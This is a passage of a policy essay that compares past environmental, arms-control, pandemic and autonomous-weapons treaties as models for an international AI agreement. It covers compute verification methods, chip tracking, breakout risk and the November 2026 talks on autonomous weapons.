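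It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the treaties. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing, which both governments had their own reasons to support. But the conferences gave every government a regular occasion to announce a target, and gave investors some idea of where policy was heading. The convention probably helped, though far less than its members had said was necessary.

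### Why the results differ

The ozone and climate treaties differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate a single cause of their different results, but some explanations fit the history better than others.

The strongest evidence concerns costs and benefits. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares what the United States expected from each protocol. American officials had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country had acted. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. These figures depend heavily on assumptions, especially about how much weight to give people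 in the distant future. But a government that believed them would have wanted the Montreal Protocol and avoided the Kyoto Protocol, however well it was drafted.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped keep the cost of the Montreal Protocol down, but for many uses they were not yet on the market in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it as the negotiations advanced, so the prospect of a treaty was one reason substitutes appeared. Solar power also became cheap after governments subsidised it. However, fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so replacing them was a much bigger task than replacing CFCs.

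DuPont also had little to gain from delay. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the substitutes at higher prices. A country that depends on oil exports has no such replacement to sell. Donald Trump's record fits this explanation. In *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, the environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke points out that Trump signed a law in his first term to phase down HFCs at the request of industry groups. HFCs matter almost entirely because they warm the climate, yet he has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

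Having few producers makes limits easier to monitor, but it helps only if governments are willing to confront those producers. A few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, which is often given as another reason ozone was easier to address than climate. Fossil fuel production, however, is also more concentrated than people tend to think. The Carbon Majors database links 57 companies and states to about 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022. Governments could in principle have negotiated limits on those producers, but the producers were powerful and their customers depended on them.

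In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to trade restrictions. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it was following the rules. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell, which gave them a stronger reason to join. The protocol could not enter into force until countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so the restrictions applied to a large market from the start. Neither Kyoto nor Paris has anything similar, but a trade ban was easier to threaten for one family of chemicals than for everything made with fossil fuels, which would have covered most of world trade.

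Visible harm probably explains less of the difference. Pictures of the ozone hole alarmed the public and made it easier for governments to act, but nobody had proved the hole's cause when governments agreed on the first cuts. Heatwaves and floods have since made climate change visible too, but emissions have kept rising.

The ozone and climate treaties also have different voting rules. Members of the climate convention have never adopted a rule for voting on matters of substance, because oil-exporting states and others blocked it at the start. They decide by consensus, so a few countries could stop the conference from adopting the Copenhagen accord. A majority vote would have prevented that, but it could not have made the United States ratify Kyoto. Governments may also have accepted majority voting in the ozone treaty because losing a vote on CFCs would have done them little harm. Majority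 voting helped them act quickly once they were willing, but it probably did not create that willingness.

### Which of the two AI resembles

| Factor | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies | Dozens of large fuel producers, billions of users | Very few suppliers of leading chips and chipmaking machines |
| Substitutes | Many within a few years | Cheap for electricity, harder for some industries | Existing AI for many tasks, none for superintelligence |
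| Trade restrictions | In the protocol from 1987 | None in the treaties | Export controls on chips, outside any treaty |
| Visible harm | Ozone hole reported in 1985 | Increasingly visible | Catastrophic harm still a forecast |
| Who gains from delay | Few of the main producers | Fuel exporters and heavy users | Leading developers and their governments |
| Tightening the rules | Qualified majority | Consensus | Not yet decided |

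The chip supply chain is the best reason to compare AI with ozone. Advanced chipmaking depends on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, and is far more concentrated than CFC production was. A treaty could set conditions for receiving the chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. The risk of losing access to leading chips would give most countries a strong reason to join.

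Trade restrictions on non-members would be a weaker reason to join for the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. China already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry. If the United States stayed outside, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to cut off a country they rely on for their defence, which is very hard to imagine. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions worked because the largest users had joined. An AI treaty could copy the protocol's condition for entry into force, for example by requiring ratification by states that hold two thirds of the world's AI computing power. Members would then not be bound while the leading countries carried on, but the United States could prevent the treaty from ever taking effect.

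The economic stakes of an AI treaty look much more like those of climate change. The largest American technology companies made well over $300 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. That one year of spending was many times the total cost that American officials expected from the Montreal Protocol. The cost of an AI treaty would depend on where its limits began. A low compute threshold would stop work that companies already sell, while a ban on superintelligence alone would not remove any existing product. But investors have put in money expecting much more capable systems, so the companies would probably resist both.

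DuPont could support a ban because it had something else to sell. No large AI company is in that position yet. An AI company might support a ban if it could show that its systems were safe and its competitors could not, since strict rules would then bring it customers. At present, a developer that supported a ban on superintelligence would mostly be giving up its own plans.

Harvard International Review suggests that the United States and China may be even less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate change, because each fears giving the other an advantage. According to Sunstein's figures, the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. But stopping its own companies from building superintelligence might only delay the danger, since others could still catch up. A government afraid of losing control of AI would therefore have much more reason than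 the ozone negotiators to insist that its rivals accept the same limits.

Visible harm from AI may also come too late to help. The ozone hole appeared while the damage was still reversible, and treaty members could start with a partial cut and tighten it as they learned more. Campaigners fear there would be no clear proof that people could lose control of a superintelligent system until they had lost it. Smaller incidents could provide a warning, but governments would have to accept them as evidence of a worse danger, as they accepted the models of ozone loss before anyone had explained the hole.

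The adjustment procedure would be valuable in an AI treaty, because members could not exempt themselves from a lower compute threshold simply by objecting. The voting rule would determine who could block a change. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group had identified. If the treaty copied the 1987 rule, with computing power in place of consumption, the United States could block any change by itself. Under the 1990 rule, developing countries could together block a change, but the United States alone could not. American negotiators would presumably want the first rule and most other governments the second, so they would have to agree on at least the voting rule before anyone signed.

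## Whether inspections must be agreed before signature

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its members to accept inspections, but they wrote the procedures after it was in force. Supporters of an early AI treaty sometimes argue from this that verification can wait, although the precedent only supports delaying the procedures. Governments agreed to no inspections in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans a similar class of weapons, sets them out in detail.

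### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments had long discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968, Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, and in 1969 Richard Nixon gave up the American programme without waiting for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a convention in August 1971, and it opened for signature in April 1972.

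Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory can therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not provide for inspections to check which a laboratory is doing. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto when the convention was signed.

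In about 1973, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

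Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected, recalled that Soviet scientists had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States could neither expose the Soviet programme nor show that it had closed its own.

The Biological Weapons Convention was signed without provisions for inspection, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to laboratories. By spring 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

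In 2022, members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification among its seven topics. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). On verification, however, the draft would mainly create another working group to discuss the subject. Delegates were still arguing over what that group could discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The working group needs consensus, and Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records. In a message to the final session, which opened on 7 December, António Guterres said that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times'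 *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Many people had feared that biological weapons would become widespread. They never did, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. The convention made the weapons illegitimate even though nobody could check who had them.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators in Geneva worked on a treaty banning chemical weapons from 1980 to 1992. Soviet resistance to inspections held them up until 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted short-notice inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal. The United States had proposed much the same in 1984, but by 1991 it wanted a weaker version that would protect its own secret sites. Under the compromise, a country must let inspectors in but can cover equipment and restrict where inspectors go. During the talks, governments ran trial inspections at their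 own chemical plants to find out which procedures worked.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. One annex sorts chemicals into three lists, mainly by the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them. The verification annex, much longer than the treaty itself, sets out what members must declare, how quickly they must admit inspectors and what equipment the inspectors may bring. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited thousands of industrial sites and watched members destroy their weapons. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

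These inspections worked well for weapons that governments admitted having. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. In September 2017, the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement. Members did not add Novichok agents to the convention's lists of chemicals until 2019.

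A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects a hidden stockpile can request a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes in a survey of possible models for an AI agreement that no government has ever used this right. American law also lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, whatever the convention says.

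### How much the comparison proves

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, but the weapons it bans have been used more. Syrian forces repeatedly killed people with chemical weapons after Syria joined, while no government is known to have used biological weapons on a similar scale since the convention banning them was signed in 1972. Armies had generally found biological weapons hard to control and of doubtful use in battle, so many governments gave up little by renouncing them.

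Timing also mattered a great deal. In 1972 the Soviet Union refused almost all inspections on its territory, so a biological weapons convention requiring them would probably have failed. By the time the chemical weapons talks ended, the Cold War was over, and both Russia and the United States had ageing stockpiles that were dangerous to keep.

Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones. An army needs them by the tonne, whereas a laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a small sample in the same equipment that makes vaccines. The chemical industry helped design the chemical weapons inspections, while American drug companies worried about their trade secrets and lobbied against much of the biological protocol.

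An AI treaty could probably leave inspection procedures for later, but omitting the duty to accept inspections would be risky. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its members to accept inspections, and they agreed on the procedures soon afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention included no such duty, and its members have failed for more than fifty years to add one.

### What inspectors of AI could check

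Like chemical plants, the large data centres that train leading AI models are expensive, conspicuous and hard to move. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the specialised chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin such visits immediately.

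Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to an estimate by the United Nations' scientific advisers in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips and could name the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of many of the rest, but that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

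Counting chips would not show whether they were running existing models, which a treaty might allow, or training much larger ones. Their electricity use gives some indication of which they are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, typically about once a second. In the model of power use in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), chips that answer users' questions show no such rhythm. But an operator could hide the training signal by smoothing out the fluctuations around that frequency.

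Under a more thorough method, a data centre's operator declares every job its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a small random sample to see whether they get the same results. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, not enough is left for a forbidden training run. The main difficulty is that inspectors would need computers that both governments trusted not to leak the model or the data.

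Inspectors could avoid looking at the jobs at all by restricting the connections between chips. Training across a large data centre requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. This would protect commercial secrets better, although developers are finding ways to train models over slow connections more effectively.

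### What they would struggle to check

Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can detect most sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site of that size usually has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government would also be trying to hide its sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

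*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in about three days, and 1,000 could finish it in about a month. Satellites alone could not enforce the limit, because they could miss clusters of this size.

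The draft tries to deal with this by banning any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for the same run. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers to find groups that small. The ban would work better on new chips, which inspectors could track from the factory, than on chips hidden before the treaty began.

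Research into better algorithms is even harder to inspect, and in this respect AI looks more like biology. Better algorithms make any compute limit less effective, and a team may not need much equipment to develop them. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

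Researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and running them would make the researchers easier to catch. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and most would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. AI systems are also taking over more of the research. Inspectors could monitor these systems more closely than they could monitor people, without violating anyone's privacy. But copies could run on hidden chips, and they would never defect and reveal the work, as a human researcher might.

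MIRI's draft would ban the most dangerous research and verify the ban with interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. Scher, who helped write it, called this one of the plan's weak points in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would instead make all AI research public so each could see what the other was learning. This would remove much of the advantage of secret work, but it would also give every country without inspectors the same discoveries.

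### Which methods are ready

Assessments published since late 2024 broadly agree about which methods governments could use soon.

| What inspectors want to know | Main method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where declared chips are, and how many | Visits, counts and cameras | Usable now |
| Where new chips go | Tracking from the factory | Feasible, if producers and their governments cooperate |
| Whether large data centres are hidden | Satellite images, power records, intelligence | Usable now, less reliable against concealment |
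| Whether small ones are hidden | Sales records, informants, intelligence | Usable now, but unreliable |
| What declared chips are doing | Repeating jobs, monitoring networks and power | Laboratory tests and pilots |
| The same, from the chips' own records | Secure meters built into chips | Years of development |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, auditors, review of code | Partly usable, effectiveness unknown |

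*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check large-scale computing. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could use these with little preparation, but nobody knows how many violations they would catch. The other three depend on security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on all six, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

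Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods and found that those a treaty would need most were generally the least developed. Physical inspection was the main exception. By one estimate Ansari cites, secure meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started in January 2027, inspectors could rely on the meters between 2032 and 2035.

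Software that identifies AI training from data such as power and network use has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but on computers whose operators were not trying to fool it. Ansari found no systematic test against operators who were trying to. Work on electrical signals is at an even earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) is based on measurements from a single chip.

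Governments could make up for immature verification technology by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors inside a data centre can often replace devices that do not exist yet, and MIRI's draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator could switch the chips off, which is easy to check. Verification therefore looks technically possible today, but American companies and the Chinese government would both hate the intrusion. Engineers could make a treaty more acceptable by inventing less intrusive ways to check the same things.

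### Methods first or commitments first

One view is that verification methods must come before any treaty, because no state will sign what it cannot check. Baker and colleagues warn that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since acting alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Some American critics add that courts would hold American companies to a weakly inspected treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home. The methods closest to ready, such as whistleblowing, would do least to reassure these critics, because whistleblowers take much greater risks in a dictatorship.

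Those who want verification methods first also propose ways to develop them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, and build sites for testing it and one data centre that outsiders could verify completely. Working equipment could make an agreement easier to reach. Scher and Thiergart say that verification methods have sometimes helped bring about arms-control treaties.

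The opposite view is that governments and companies will not pay for an inspection system until states have committed to using it. Chip companies have little reason to redesign their products for a treaty that may never exist. Inspectors also need to practise in real data centres against people trying to deceive them, and for a treaty between rivals this requires permission from both governments.

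Engineers have already disproved the strictest version of this argument. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system to recheck the work of a rack of NVIDIA chips, according to its own article, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The article also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These projects are useful, but checking a few racks with cooperative owners is very different from checking a national system whose government wants to cheat.

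The system for verifying the nuclear test ban was developed partly before signature and partly after. Scientists from many countries began joint trials of earthquake sensors in 1984, ten years before treaty negotiations started, and showed that the method worked at a small scale. Signing the treaty in 1996 led governments to provide the money for most of the monitoring network and build it. The network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, even though the treaty is not in force.

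Governments signed the biological convention although they could not check compliance, so the claim that no state will sign what it cannot check is too strong. But the United States had already given up the weapons and the Soviet Union kept its own, so neither risked much by trusting the other. A government that stopped a programme it valued under a ban on superintelligence would risk more. Such a government could still start talks and agree to test inspection methods during them, as the chemical negotiators did. It might even sign, if the treaty would bind it only after those methods had passed agreed tests.

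### Whether states could break out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more fundamental objection in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy. A country that secretly raced ahead to superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage within months. Every government would fear that others would do this, so none could safely keep to the treaty.

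Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble complete nuclear disarmament, after which the first superpower to rebuild its weapons could threaten the other. By contrast, when the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few hundred more would have gained little. Instead of a ban, the essay recommends that the United States and its allies build a clear lead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts safety rules.

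Defenders of international cooperation reply that Aschenbrenner assumed breakout would be easy without examining how governments might prevent it. Inspections, controls on cloud computing and security features in chips could all make breakout harder. Leaders who took the dangers seriously might decide that an all-out race was worse than losing the chance to win, especially if a treaty gave them a share of the benefits and a say in decisions. If a complete ban proved unstable, governments could agree on narrower rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on missile defence.

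The reply is right that Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on facts about verification that the essay hardly discusses. It is less convincing about a government that cheats openly. Suppose a country had a million H100s in monitored data centres and expelled the inspectors. At the speed assumed above, it could use all the chips to complete a training run a thousand times larger than MIRI's limit in about a month. Other governments would know about the violation at once, as inspections are meant to ensure, but they would have only weeks to respond.

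Negotiators could lengthen that time by reducing the number of chips in each country, or by keeping some switched off and partly dismantled. *Plan A* relies on a harsher deterrent, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could presumably destroy the other's data centres. Any of these measures would be difficult to agree on and would have to be in place before the ban took effect, because a government that had already expelled the inspectors would have no reason to accept such a measure.

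## When the postponed part is the disputed part: pandemics and autonomous weapons

The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the inspection procedures for later, but both superpowers wanted them written. In two recent cases, governments postponed the question that divided them most. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the annex on how countries share dangerous germs and the vaccines that companies make from them. In November 2026, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to write an "instrument" on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

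### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

In March 2021, the leaders of more than twenty countries published a joint article calling for a pandemic treaty. They wanted better early warning, data sharing and distribution of vaccines, but they proposed no rules. That December, WHO members set up a body to negotiate a text by May 2024. It missed the deadline. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025.

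By then members had agreed on the outline of a bargain. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In return, manufacturers that joined the system would offer WHO about a fifth of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produced during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. Members left the working rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS.

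No country can sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it enters into force. This order protects poorer countries. If the agreement had taken effect first, they would have had to monitor and report outbreaks while waiting for an annex that richer countries would have had less reason to finish. But this order also means that the whole agreement, including the parts nobody disputes, has no legal force yet.

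Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compared the two models that members discussed in July 2026. Under both models, a laboratory that found a new virus would give its sample a permanent identifier that would stay attached to any genetic sequence made from the sample. In both, a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO would also handle the samples, recognised databases would hold the sequences, and users would accept legally binding terms.

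Under the African countries' model, the country that supplied a sample would keep control of it and of the raw data, and users would take on binding duties early. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. The two sides disagree about whether users must register before they see a sequence, whether they may download the raw data, and when they must start giving something in return.

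Most of the bargain depends on these questions about database access. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence. Nobody had to sign a contract first, which saved time but also meant that Moderna took on no duty to share the vaccine. Poorer countries may again get nothing if companies can download sequences anonymously, but requiring every researcher to sign a contract first may delay the next vaccine for everyone.

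Members also disagree about the contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that blanket duties could slow research, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system. Under one alternative, the annex would contain only minimum requirements, and WHO would negotiate a separate contract with each manufacturer.

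In September 2026, members failed to reach consensus on which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how to set up an advisory group. Ramakrishnan (2026) nevertheless reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates thought their positions were converging, and that some saw no reason to rush.

The assembly had expected to consider the annex in May 2026. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that members needed more time, and the assembly gave them another year. After another round of talks in November, members again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, countries will be able to sign the agreement six years after their leaders first proposed it.

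### Why the annex is late

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks who favours early talks on AI, attributes the pandemic treaty's difficulties to the lack of a shared aim. This fits the first few years of negotiations fairly well. The leaders who called for a treaty in 2021 wanted it to cover nearly everything a government might do about a pandemic, so negotiators had to work out which problem to solve as well as how to solve it.

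It fits the dispute over the annex less well. Since May 2025, members have had a written aim: to share pathogens and benefits rapidly and "on an equal footing". Later that year, the Brazilian co-chair of the talks, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of "a strong common understanding on critical issues", according to WHO. Chairs have good reason to sound hopeful, and he was too optimistic about the timetable, but members had agreed on the system's purpose and even on the share of production.

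A simpler explanation is that the annex affects who gets vaccines and how much drug companies earn. Most of the big drug companies are in rich countries, and many poorer countries expect to supply samples and then wait in line for the vaccines. Stricter terms would give poorer countries more doses and cost the companies money. Governments can sincerely share the aim of an equal footing and still fight over every clause that determines how much they must give up for it.

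The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, attributes the delay to procedure and argues that the talks could have ended sooner if developing countries' proposals had been the basis of the work (South Centre, 2026). They could have, but talks usually end sooner when one side accepts the other's draft. Still, developing countries had arrived with contracts already written, so the problem was not a shortage of detail.

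An earlier dispute over influenza suggests that a clear, narrow aim helps but does not make this kind of bargain quick. By early 2007, Indonesia had stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members took four years, until 2011, to agree on a system for sharing one kind of virus, influenza with pandemic potential. Under that system, manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines or other help. The annex has to set up a similar system for pathogens nobody has seen yet, and without the United States, which left WHO in January 2026 and is home to several of the largest vaccine makers.

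### Autonomous weapons: from 2014 to the agreed "elements"

WHO members agreed that the pandemic agreement would be binding, but governments have not agreed that rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, should be. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm people indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the CCW as a framework convention with five protocols, each on one kind of weapon.

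The CCW's best-known success is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them. The convention has 128 parties, and 111 states had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks.

Experts met informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2021, the parties could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Two years later, they asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025), although they had not yet decided whether the instrument would be a treaty.

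The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a UN transcript. The report's working definition of an autonomous weapon is a weapon combined with technical components that together can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The definition excludes systems for which the people planning an attack choose the particular target and the timing.

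日本時事新聞 also summarised the measures in the report. States should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much, and cannot shift responsibility for an attack onto it.

The experts had therefore made progress on the definition, which people who raise the specificity objection tend to see as the main obstacle, but they had not agreed on what to forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. Many governments supported the ban on unpredictable weapons, but it was dropped from the final report.

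Support for starting negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At a forum in New York that month, the Austrian foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that the time for discussing where to act was over (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge CCW members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

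### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. They had several proposals, including one from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes Schialer's timetable. The table compares the proposals with the mandate that members adopted.

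| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

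The American government argued that states could apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratifications, and update it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven countries that wanted a protocol replied that members should deal with the remaining issues in negotiations instead of going over them again beforehand.

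By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. The CCW already leaves the specific rules to protocols, so a framework protocol might have postponed those rules a second time.

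The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. During the night, the majority gave up the framework protocol for an ordinary protocol, then for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that members would presume to be a protocol, and then for an instrument without that presumption. By about two in the morning, the draft left open whether the result would be binding, but it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By about half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

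The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Members had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞 reports that the UN's final document leaves the nature of that instrument open and does not use the word "negotiate". It also does not name the countries that objected. The experts will meet for two weeks in 2027 and must recommend in a 2028 report whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

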